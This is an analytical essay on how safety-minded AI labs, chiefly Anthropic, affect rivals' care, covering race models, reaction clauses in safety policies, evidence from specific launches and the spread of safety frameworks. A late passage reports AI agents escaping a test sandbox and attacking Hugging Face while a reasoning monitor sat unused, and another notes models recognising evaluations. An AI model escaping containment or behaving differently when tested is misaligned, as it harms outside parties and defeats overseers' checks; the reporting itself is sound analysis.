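The two approaches disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find the danger lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to pace themselves. The results probably differ because teams choose only once in the first model and repeatedly in the second. A team that chooses once has a reason to cut precautions if it knows a rival is close. When firms choose repeatedly, each needs to see that the other is still holding back. Both findings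 concern information about capabilities, so neither counts against publishing safety methods.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also divides the pressure to go fast into three parts: impatience for rewards, the harm that each developer's risks do to others, and the contest itself. An impatient company would hurry even without competitors, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of a rival's haste to the lab it is racing.

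In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A simulation using a few simple conditional strategies reproduced these patterns.

These players differ from executives, who have lawyers, boards and reputations, so we can't infer much about AI companies from the size of the effect. But its direction matters for a race to the top. Amodei says such a race works better for a company in the lead, yet a lead puts rivals behind, and these players were less careful when they were behind.

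### Safety policies as reaction rules

A frontier safety framework can contain a reaction rule, which sets out how the company's safeguards will change if a rival's do. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, contained very little of this. Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. When judging how much risk a Claude model added, it would not treat a danger as already present just because a competitor's model posed it too. Anthropic said this was to avoid a race to the bottom.

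The only exception was for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. Anthropic could then imagine loosening its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would explain itself publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor with poor safeguards would not have met this description.

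METR, the nonprofit that helped develop the idea of such policies, had suggested a wider exception in 2023. As Karnofsky recounts, METR proposed that a company could keep scaling if it thought the risks from other developers were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

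Anthropic adopted a broader clause in the second version of its policy, in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a light revision of that version, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and so poses a serious risk to the world. The other developer need not be a rogue state. If Anthropic used the clause, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

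Anthropic justified this by saying the extra risk from its own models would be small in such a situation. This is a marginal-risk argument, which compares the risk a company adds with the danger others already create. It has the same weakness as a comparison of care scores, because the lab may have helped create the danger it treats as given. If a rival dropped its safeguards to keep up with Claude, some of the rival's risk would also be a consequence of Anthropic's decisions, but the marginal-risk argument attributes all of it to the rival.

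Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone because, if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

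Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. Two of them concern highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
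- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay as needed to do so.
- If any competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund compare where Anthropic's old and new policies start. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and might lower them if competitors had weak ones. It now starts with weaker commitments and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

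When two companies are level and each will do whatever the other does, the outcome can depend on where they start. If both begin with strong safeguards, they keep them until one weakens its own. If both begin with weak safeguards, each waits for the other, and they may stay there indefinitely even though both would prefer to be stricter together. Anthropic's commitment to slow down when it is ahead could end this standoff, but only if someone gets ahead.

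Williams and Freund also worry about the example Anthropic set. Many companies modeled their frameworks on its policy, and some may now weaken their own commitments without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. Rivals would then become less careful by following Anthropic, even without competitive pressure, because imitation raises standards only if the lab being copied is raising its own.

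Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that rivals would not have matched a pause, and that some unnamed companies close to the frontier would see a competitor's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Yet Karnofsky expects good risk reports from Anthropic to push other companies to write good ones. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and had argued for the change for about a year, so this is an advocate's judgment. But it makes sense that rivals would react differently to the two practices, because a risk report takes some staff time, while a pause could set a company back by a generation of models. A lab could therefore raise its rivals' reporting standards without making them more willing to slow down, and might even make them less willing.

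Later revisions made the policy sound less dependent on competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it added that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even in cases that the three commitments don't cover, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

OpenAI has a clause like Anthropic's old one, but with more conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, so a prediction is not enough. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards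 must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. In May 2026 OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The requirement to stay above the other developer prevents OpenAI from becoming equally careless, but it also guarantees that OpenAI will remain the more careful of the two, however far both fall. Suppose a rival's level of care drops from 50 to 20, and a company with this rule then drops from 70 to 25. The company could still truthfully say it was more careful than its rival, despite having fallen by 45 points. The other conditions might prevent a fall of that size, but nobody could detect one just by comparing the company with its rival.

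OpenAI also takes account of rivals without using the clause. When its safety advisers decide whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other factors, the risk from other companies' models that have already crossed the same thresholds. Anthropic ruled out that kind of reasoning in 2023 and now permits it with extra disclosure. If Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high, it must publish a comparison with competitors, an account of the benefits of continuing and a record of its efforts to get regulation. It doesn't have to consider how much its own releases contributed to what competitors are doing.

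These clauses are good evidence that companies are willing to react to each other, because a company has little reason to advertise a willingness it doesn't have, but they are not evidence that any company has reacted. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. The weaker pause pledges that the Future of Life Institute found at Google DeepMind and Meta don't settle whether companies have reacted, because a company can change a pledge without changing how it tests its next model. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept all its existing protections when it weakened its promises about future ones.

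A company can also react without invoking a clause, either by shortening its tests within the limits of its policy or by changing the policy. Anthropic changed its policy in 2026 without invoking its 2024 exception. Karnofsky considered waiting to introduce the new policy until Anthropic needed the exception, but he preferred to revise it early. He feared that a last-minute change would teach other developers that they could drop commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. So a search for formal uses of such clauses would miss what was probably the most important change in Anthropic's promises.

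### What happens when the lab reacts too

If companies respond to each other, a change at one can set off several rounds of changes at both. Suppose the lab's care score moves by 0.5 points for each point its rival's moves, and the rival's moves by 0.4 points for each point the lab's moves. Suppose also that a launch by the lab frightens the rival into cutting its care score by 10 points. The table tracks how far each score has moved from its starting value.

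| Step | Rival's care | Lab's care | Lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival cuts its care | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| The lab reacts | −10 | −5 | +5 |
| The rival reacts | −12 | −5 | +7 |
| The lab reacts again | −12 | −6 | +6 |
| The rival reacts again | −12.4 | −6 | +6.4 |
| Both settle | −12.5 | −6.25 | +6.25 |

If a is the lab's reaction per point, b is the rival's and x is the original shock, the changes settle at

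change in rival's care = x/(1 − ab)

change in lab's care = ax/(1 − ab)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the shock of −10 is divided by 0.8. These reaction rates are invented but not extreme for a race. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's best reply moved by about 0.33 points for each point its opponent cut precautions and by about 0.61 points for each point the opponent raised them.

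The reactions make the harm larger and the change in the lab's lead smaller. If the lab accounts for 30% of the industry's activity, the original shock alone lowers the industry's average care by 7 points, and the reactions bring the total drop to 10.6 points. With the reactions, the lab's lead grows by 6.25 points instead of 10. If the lab matched its rival point for point, its lead would not change, but both companies would end up 16.7 points less careful.

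The bias still equals r − n, but it no longer equals the change in the lead. Suppose the lab began at 70 and the rival at 50, and they end at 63.75 and 37.5. The observed gap is 26.25. The clean gap compares the lab's present score of 63.75 with the rival's original 50, which gives 13.75. The observed gap is too large by 12.5, the full amount by which the rival's care fell. Half of this error comes from the wider lead. The other half is the decline in the lab's own care, which would be visible if the lab were compared with its own past instead of with the rival.

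Feedback also makes it hard to measure how strongly companies influence each other. Someone who saw the lab fall by 6.25 points and the rival by 12.5 might conclude that the rival loses 2 points of care for every point the lab loses, when the true figure is 0.4. Most of the rival's decline came from the original shock, and the rival's decline caused the lab's. To estimate how the rival reacts to the lab, one would need a change in the lab's care that had nothing to do with its rivals, such as a safety rule that a court imposes on that lab alone.

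The same arithmetic applies when the rival improves. If it adopts a safety method from the lab and initially gains 10 points, it ends up 12.5 points higher and the lab 6.25 points higher. The lab's lead shrinks by 6.25 points, while the industry's average care rises by 10.6.

In the niche case, where the rival becomes more careful as the lab becomes less so, b is negative and the reactions dampen the shock. With b at −0.4, a racing shock of −10 lowers the rival's care by 8.3 points and the lab's by 4.2. If a times b is 1 or more, each round of cuts is at least as large as the one before, and care falls until something else stops it. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar process, in which each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others. When skill hardly matters in their model, the process ends with no precautions.

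A lab can avoid much of this by matching only improvements. Suppose it raises its care by 0.5 points for each point its rival improves, but doesn't change when the rival gets worse. A racing shock that lowers the rival's care by 10 points then isn't amplified, and the industry's average care falls by 7 points instead of 10.6. A gain of 10 points still grows to 12.5. The lab's lead would widen by 10 points after the bad shock and shrink by only 6.25 after the good one. The comparison with its rival would therefore reflect more of the damage than of the improvement, and the damage would make the lab look better.

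## Evidence that safety labs made rivals faster or less careful

People who accuse Anthropic of worsening the AI race usually have a particular release in mind, and at least once OpenAI seems to have hurried because of Anthropic. But the racing effect, r, includes only the care that a rival gave up because of competition with the judged lab. Any alleged case therefore raises four questions. Did the rival, or somebody inside it, give the lab's move as the reason? Did the change follow soon after the rival learned of the move? Did the rival take less care, or only work faster? Would another competitor have caused the same change?

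People most often skip the question of whether rivals became less careful. A company can launch sooner by working through a holiday or moving staff from another product, and neither makes the launch less safe. Speed may still be dangerous because it leaves everyone else less time to prepare, and someone who fears that should hold it against Anthropic. But speed alone doesn't distort a comparison of how carefully two companies behave.

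### OpenAI's hurry to launch ChatGPT

The best-documented case is from November 2022, before Anthropic had released a product. According to a Reuters story that Daily Sabah published in 2026, OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heard rumors that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. ChatGPT came out about two weeks later, on November 30.

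Several insiders said OpenAI released ChatGPT because of Anthropic, and the timing fits. But they were speaking more than three years later, when Anthropic had become OpenAI's main competitor, and they may have remembered its part as larger than it was. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, the programmer Simon Willison summarized an account from early 2023 in which OpenAI did so mainly to keep "other companies", in the plural, from upstaging it.

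It is less clear whether OpenAI took less care. The Verge (2024) reported that most of the system already existed when the two-week sprint began, but that nobody had tested it for security vulnerabilities. The team canceled its Thanksgiving plans and concentrated on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that some employees still feared OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product. According to an account that Willison (2023) quotes, many employees who weren't directly involved, including people in safety roles, didn't realize that the launch had happened.

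OpenAI launched ChatGPT without the knowledge of some of its safety staff, and probably took less care than it would have with four more months. But it doesn't seem to have rushed GPT-4, its more capable model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports, citing a *Financial Times* investigation, that evaluators had six months to test GPT-4. The model came out in March 2023, so its testing overlapped with the rush to release ChatGPT.

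The evidence supports the claim that Anthropic made the boom ChatGPT set off begin about four months early, but not that it caused the boom. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have launched its assistant in March 2023 anyway. Critics sometimes blame Anthropic for the whole chain of events because Google's alarmed response to ChatGPT is a well-known example of one company reacting to another.

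Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 and held it back to do safety research, so OpenAI was racing against an unreleased product. Holding a model back doesn't stop rivals from racing if they know or suspect that it exists.

### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, the first of its models that could seriously be called the best on the market. People worried about AI risk argued over the release, and many of them had understood Anthropic to have promised not to push the frontier forward. In its *Core views on AI safety*, the company had written that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it was then releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

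People who defended the release of Claude 3 pointed out that "race dynamics" could mean either that OpenAI would respond by testing its next model less, or that it would move researchers and computing power from safety to capabilities. If OpenAI brought its next model forward by three months, it could hardly shorten training, because it needed a better model than Claude 3, so the time would probably come out of product development or safety testing. Even if shorter tests did no harm with that model, they could set a precedent for more dangerous ones.

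The defenders nevertheless thought this unlikely. Claude 3 was only slightly ahead, and Google was also putting pressure on OpenAI. Safety researchers have different skills and motives from the people who make models more capable, so OpenAI couldn't easily reassign them. The defenders also expected that the news would get out if OpenAI took computing power away from its safety team.

Two months later, similar news did become public. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history on a personal website, recounts that Leike resigned and said his team was short of computing power because OpenAI was using it to train commercial models. But he blamed OpenAI's own leaders for putting products first. He then joined Anthropic.

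The release date of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-4o, is also weak evidence of a racing effect. GPT-4o came out ten weeks after Claude 3, but also one day before Google's annual developer conference, and no known statement or document from OpenAI connects its release with Claude 3.

### Competition over coding tools

Anthropic's pressure on OpenAI became much easier to document in late 2025, when an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, won over developers and their employers. In March 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that OpenAI was acting as if it were in a code red, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. 凤凰网's *领先优势丧失、上市蒙阴影，OpenAI如何被Anthropic反超？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, also describes OpenAI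 releasing a series of coding models as it tried to catch up with Anthropic.

The reason and the timing both fit, but OpenAI mostly gave up other products. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* lists the video app Sora, a partnership with Disney and the Atlas browser, whose resources went to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Taking engineers off a video app doesn't make a coding model less safe.

Much of the contest was over price and convenience. In June 2026 OpenAI offered companies two months of free Codex if they switched from rival tools, along with software to move their work over in one click. Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50% within hours. The two companies clearly watch each other closely, but a company can offer a discount without compromising safety.

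Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to focus on raising capital, supply chains and data centers, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. He told staff this as OpenAI prepared a major model and closed Sora, which employees had called a drain on computing power needed to compete with Anthropic and Google. The change left Altman less time for safety, but the teams could have done just as well under someone else. The reason he gave was the need to build on an enormous scale.

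Other competitors provoked the same kind of alarm. OpenAI had declared an eight-week code red in December 2025, which *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes as an effort to fend off Google. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman attributed the company's change of strategy to a belief that its main language models were the right technology to bet on, rather than to competition. Simo's remarks are better evidence of OpenAI's motives because she was speaking to staff, while Brockman was speaking to a journalist. But a manager trying to hurry staff along also has reason to exaggerate a threat.

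Anthropic reacted to OpenAI as well. Reuters reported that in late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. So some of the pressure OpenAI felt in 2026 was a delayed result of its own progress.

### Shorter safety tests

The clearest evidence that OpenAI took less care comes from a case in which there is little sign that Anthropic played a part. In April 2025 City AM reported that evaluators had days to test OpenAI's new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one tester called this reckless. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model as o3 and reports that people involved described less thorough tests and too few resources. OpenAI defended its use of automated tools and its testing of nearly finished versions.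 Automation can save time without reducing care, but it wouldn't explain why testers found the work less thorough.

Both accounts name Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to keep up with. Neither includes Anthropic, although Anthropic had released a preview of Claude Code two months earlier. Journalists often give examples rather than full lists, so Anthropic may still have been a factor, but the omission is some evidence against it being the main cause.

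Fifteen months later the complaint had spread beyond OpenAI. Outside evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks, as American AI companies raced to bring out new models (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Tests had also become more expensive, companies restricted how heavily evaluators could use a model, and models had begun to recognize when they were being tested. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thought testing periods were short because evaluators depend on companies to give them access voluntarily.

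Competition with Anthropic may have contributed here. OpenAI released at least four versions of its main model between December 2025 and July 2026, partly to catch up with Anthropic, and faster releases leave less time to test each one. This is the most plausible way Anthropic could have made OpenAI less careful in 2026. But this inference combines reports about why OpenAI hurried with separate reports about how little time evaluators had, and no insider has publicly connected the two.

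Even a proven connection wouldn't establish the size of r. Suppose shorter tests lowered OpenAI's care by 20 points, and the pressure to shorten them came equally from Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. If the four companies' effects add up, Anthropic's racing effect would be 5 points. But if pressure from any three of them would have been enough to cause the whole drop, Anthropic's racing effect would be zero, because OpenAI would have shortened its tests just as much without Anthropic. The same would be true of each of the others, so competition could have caused the whole drop even though removing any one company wouldn't have prevented it.

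### Rivals during the Mythos delay

Anthropic did roughly what its critics had wanted when it held back its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had the models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing this (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

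OpenAI didn't slow down after Anthropic first gave the cybersecurity industry access to Mythos. A week later, in mid-April, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber to selected users. OpenAI said that defenses had to grow along with the capabilities of its coming models (Constellation Research, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program*, 2026). It had started its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February, before the Mythos announcement (Willison, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). So although the release date looks like a reaction to Anthropic, the plan behind the release probably wasn't.

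By early May OpenAI had nearly caught up. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported results from a UK AI Security Institute test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos in 3 of 10, a difference too small to show which model was better. No model before Mythos had completed it. Anthropic was then limiting Mythos to about 40 organizations, while OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public with stricter safeguards and was offering a more permissive version to defenders it had vetted.

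OpenAI therefore used the gap to offer wider access, but nothing suggests that it weakened its safeguards because of Mythos. If it would have released GPT-5.5 in the same way without Anthropic, the contrast between the two companies that spring was a real difference in care, and the comparison was not contaminated. The delay did little to ease the pressure on rivals, perhaps because they knew from April what Anthropic had. In the race models, care eases the pressure only by slowing a lab down. A lab that demonstrates a model but withholds it sells later but is no less advanced, and OpenAI seems to have responded to how advanced Anthropic was.

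Anthropic's strict rules may also give its rivals a selling point. Amodei says that competitors sometimes try to win customers from Anthropic by pointing out how much its biological safeguards block. That resembles the niche case from the race models. But a competitor that hasn't loosened its own safeguards can still make this pitch if Anthropic has become stricter.

OpenAI did slow down later in the year, because of problems with its own AI systems. In late July, some of its unreleased AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. After finding further problems in a training run, OpenAI paused the run and halted several experimental projects, as iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) reported. Its annualized revenue was well behind Anthropic's at the time, at roughly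 $40 billion against more than $65 billion, according to ThePrint. Players in the race experiment took more risks when they were behind, but OpenAI paused while it was behind, so competition didn't override everything else.

爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *TIME* cover story, reports that during the same episode OpenAI had a tool that could have raised an alarm by monitoring the models' reasoning, but hadn't switched it on. OpenAI said it had underestimated the models. A company in a hurry might make that mistake more easily, but a company with no competitors could make it too.

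### Did Anthropic's founders accelerate the field?

Some critics focus on the careers of Anthropic's founders more than on any one release. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and pushed to make the models larger as fast as possible, on the theory that a lead would leave time for safety. Several future founders worked on the 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. GPT-3 then prompted researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta to ask for the resources to build similar models. The critics add that the same people later left OpenAI and started a competitor, and by 2023 were seeking about a billion dollars to build a model ten times as capable as any then available.

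Much of this can't be part of r even if all of it is true, because Anthropic's founders would still have built GPT-3 at OpenAI if Anthropic had never existed. Their earlier work matters when judging them as people or deciding how far to trust their reasoning about leads, but it can't have made today's comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI more flattering.

The founders' actions after 2021 do count. They added a well-funded competitor, and some critics think this also helped xAI and another start-up, Inflection, raise money sooner. Others reply that both companies would have started anyway once ChatGPT had shown how large the market was.

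Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky disputes critics' assumption that every AI company would like to go slower and speeds up only because the others do. In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that too many developers have no wish to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He said these developers would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown, mostly because fewer talented people would be doing the work.

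Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company, so this isn't a neutral opinion. If he is right, Anthropic did less harm to its rivals, and comparisons with them flatter it less. Suppose Anthropic scores 70 for care and a rival scores 50, and let r be the number of points by which Anthropic lowered the rival's score. If the rival would have scored 52 without Anthropic, r is 2, and 18 of the 20 points in Anthropic's lead are real. If the critics are right and the rival would have scored 65, r is 15 and only 5 points are real. A critic can't consistently say both that Anthropic made OpenAI reckless and that OpenAI would have been just as reckless without Anthropic.

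The argument describes OpenAI less well than it describes the industry in general. A company that doesn't want to slow down can still change its plans when a competitor appears. OpenAI had been thinking of waiting until March 2023 to launch its assistant, but it changed its mind because of rumors about Anthropic. Karnofsky also concedes that AI would advance somewhat more slowly if safety-minded people stayed out of it. Because this concession is about speed, it leaves r small, but it gives some support to anyone whose main complaint is that Anthropic shortened the time available.

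### When safety staff leave a rival

A safety lab can also make its rivals less careful by hiring people who would have made them more careful. This can happen without a race, since a rival could keep the same launch dates and still lose the researcher who would have objected to one of them. Let d be the care a rival loses because the lab drew its staff away. The rival's score is then R₀ + n − r − d, and the observed gap exceeds the clean gap by r + d − n.

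Suppose a safety researcher moves from a rival to the lab, lowering the rival's level of care by 2 points and raising the lab's by 2. The lab's lead widens by 4 points, but only 2 reflect improvement at the lab. The other 2 bias the comparison in the lab's favor, because they come from the rival getting worse. If the lab does 30% of the industry's work and the rival does the rest, the industry's average level of care falls by 0.8 points. The average rises only if the researcher adds more than about 2.3 times as much care at the lab as the rival loses, which is possible if the rival ignored their advice.

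Leike's move to Anthropic in May 2024 is the best-known example. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team after he left, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had helped to create ChatGPT, also moved to Anthropic that year. But d may be smaller than these moves suggest, because Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and might well have resigned even with no Anthropic to go to. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left at the same time and didn't go to Anthropic. The departures seem to have resulted mostly from OpenAI becoming less careful, though they probably also made it less careful.

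When Anthropic's founders left in late 2020, OpenAI lost more senior people, including Amodei, its vice president of research. They had safety concerns, but To Vima reports that they also left over power and credit, so they might not have stayed long even if they hadn't started their own company. If they had stayed, they might have restrained OpenAI's releases while continuing to make its models more capable. Nobody can say confidently which would have mattered more.

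People also move from Anthropic to OpenAI. In November 2026 Cat Wu, who had led product work on Claude Code, joined OpenAI a day after announcing her departure from Anthropic, as 凤凰网's *离职消息公布仅一天，Claude Code负责人宣布加盟OpenAI* (2026) reported. Her experience may help OpenAI build better products faster, but it doesn't offset the loss of safety researchers. If OpenAI mostly loses safety staff to Anthropic and gains product staff in return, the gap in care between the two companies will widen even if equal numbers move each way.

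### How large the racing effect is for each rival

For OpenAI, r is probably above zero but well short of Anthropic's whole lead. OpenAI made one launch about four months early and with less care, and its faster releases in 2026 may have given evaluators less time. Racing could explain the whole lead only if OpenAI would otherwise have been as careful as Anthropic. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI's biggest known cut in testing came while it was chasing Google, Meta and xAI, and its head of superalignment complained about the company's own leaders. Counting OpenAI's loss of safety staff increases the bias in Anthropic's favor, but only by the part of that loss that wouldn't have happened without Anthropic.

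No good evidence shows that Google became less careful because of Anthropic. The most likely effect on Google is indirect, through the early launch of ChatGPT, and would have been mostly on timing. For Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, a racing effect from Anthropic is little more than a possibility. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, but nothing suggests that any of them would have done better without Anthropic. So racing probably inflates judgments of Anthropic most when people compare it with OpenAI, which is the comparison they make most often. But nearly all the insider testimony is also about OpenAI, and the low estimates for the other companies rest largely on a lack of reports.

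## Evidence that safety labs made rivals more careful

The case that Anthropic raised its rivals' standards begins with their adoption of frameworks similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a February 2026 review of the policy, Anthropic credited it with the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted "within a few months". Anthropic also wrote that some companies had built similar safeguards against biological weapons and that governments had begun to require such frameworks. Each of these developments adds to the norm effect, n, only if Anthropic caused it and if it changed what rivals do as well as what they publish.

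### How the frameworks spread

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| September 26, 2023 | ARC Evals, now called METR, publishes its general proposal for such policies |
| October 26, 2023 | OpenAI tells the UK government that it is developing a Preparedness Framework |
| October 27, 2023 | Six AI companies publish safety policies at the UK government's request |
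| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| May 21, 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |

"Within a few months" is accurate for OpenAI, which published its framework 90 days after Anthropic's. OpenAI had already promised such a document, under the name "Risk-Informed Development Policy", in its October 2023 announcement *Frontier risk and preparedness*. That announcement came five weeks after Anthropic's framework, so OpenAI could have read the framework and decided to write its own, but it may also have been following an earlier plan.

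Google DeepMind did not publish its safety framework until eight months after Anthropic's, and planned to have it fully in effect only by early 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Most of the other companies published their policies later still. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the sixteen companies made their pledge in Seoul. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, so about nine of them published after promising governments that they would. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, lists six signatories without one, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu.

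### What the rivals drew on

A footnote in the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists a UK government paper, METR's proposal, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework as influences. METR is the only outside organization the company thanks. The footnote is the best direct evidence of Anthropic's influence, because a rival acknowledged it in print, but Anthropic's policy is only one of the four documents listed.

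OpenAI was vaguer in the first version of its framework, which recognized other organizations for "publishing Responsible Scaling Policies" without naming any (OpenAI, 2023). It also described the framework as a way of meeting voluntary commitments from July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy. In its October update for the UK government, OpenAI (2023) said it had chosen a different name because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without any increase in scale. OpenAI evidently had responsible scaling policies in mind when it wrote its framework, but Anthropic had not invented such policies.

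The idea of responsible scaling policies came from ARC Evals, now METR. Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with the group in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it. He told 80,000 Hours that AI companies were then somewhat interested in voluntary commitments that would make them look responsible, and that he, METR and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wanted to offer one that would do some good. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals also helped Anthropic write its policy, and Anthropic credited the group at the time with originating the approach.

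A week after Anthropic released its policy, ARC Evals (now METR) published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). ARC Evals thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. It was therefore already working toward the outcome that Anthropic later credited to its own example. Without Anthropic, ARC Evals would still have had the idea and other companies to offer it to.

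But it would have lacked a company willing to go first. Once Anthropic had accepted written limits on its own scaling, it was harder for rivals to dismiss such limits as impractical. That is a real contribution, but its size depends on how soon another company would have done the same.

The contents of the frameworks don't help separate Anthropic's influence from METR's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define dangerous capabilities, test for them and tie safeguards to the results, as METR had proposed. Anthropic's most distinctive addition was a scale of AI Safety Levels, modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Neither rival adopted it. OpenAI graded each kind of risk from low to critical, while Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" and set separate scales for protecting a model from theft and for controlling its use. If either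 had copied Anthropic's levels, we would have much clearer evidence that it was working from Anthropic's text.

### Government requests

In September 2023 the British technology secretary asked leading AI companies for their safety policies, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Amazon and Meta responded, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered. The first is "responsible capability scaling", a framework for managing risk as models become more capable.

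A government asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind about this kind of policy in the same month that Anthropic published one. The request may have influenced Anthropic too. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea, said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies, and added that "this" had motivated its own. It isn't clear whether "this" means the government's support or Anthropic's hopes for the industry. In the policy itself, Anthropic said it was following the spirit of ARC Evals' work and of emerging government policy.

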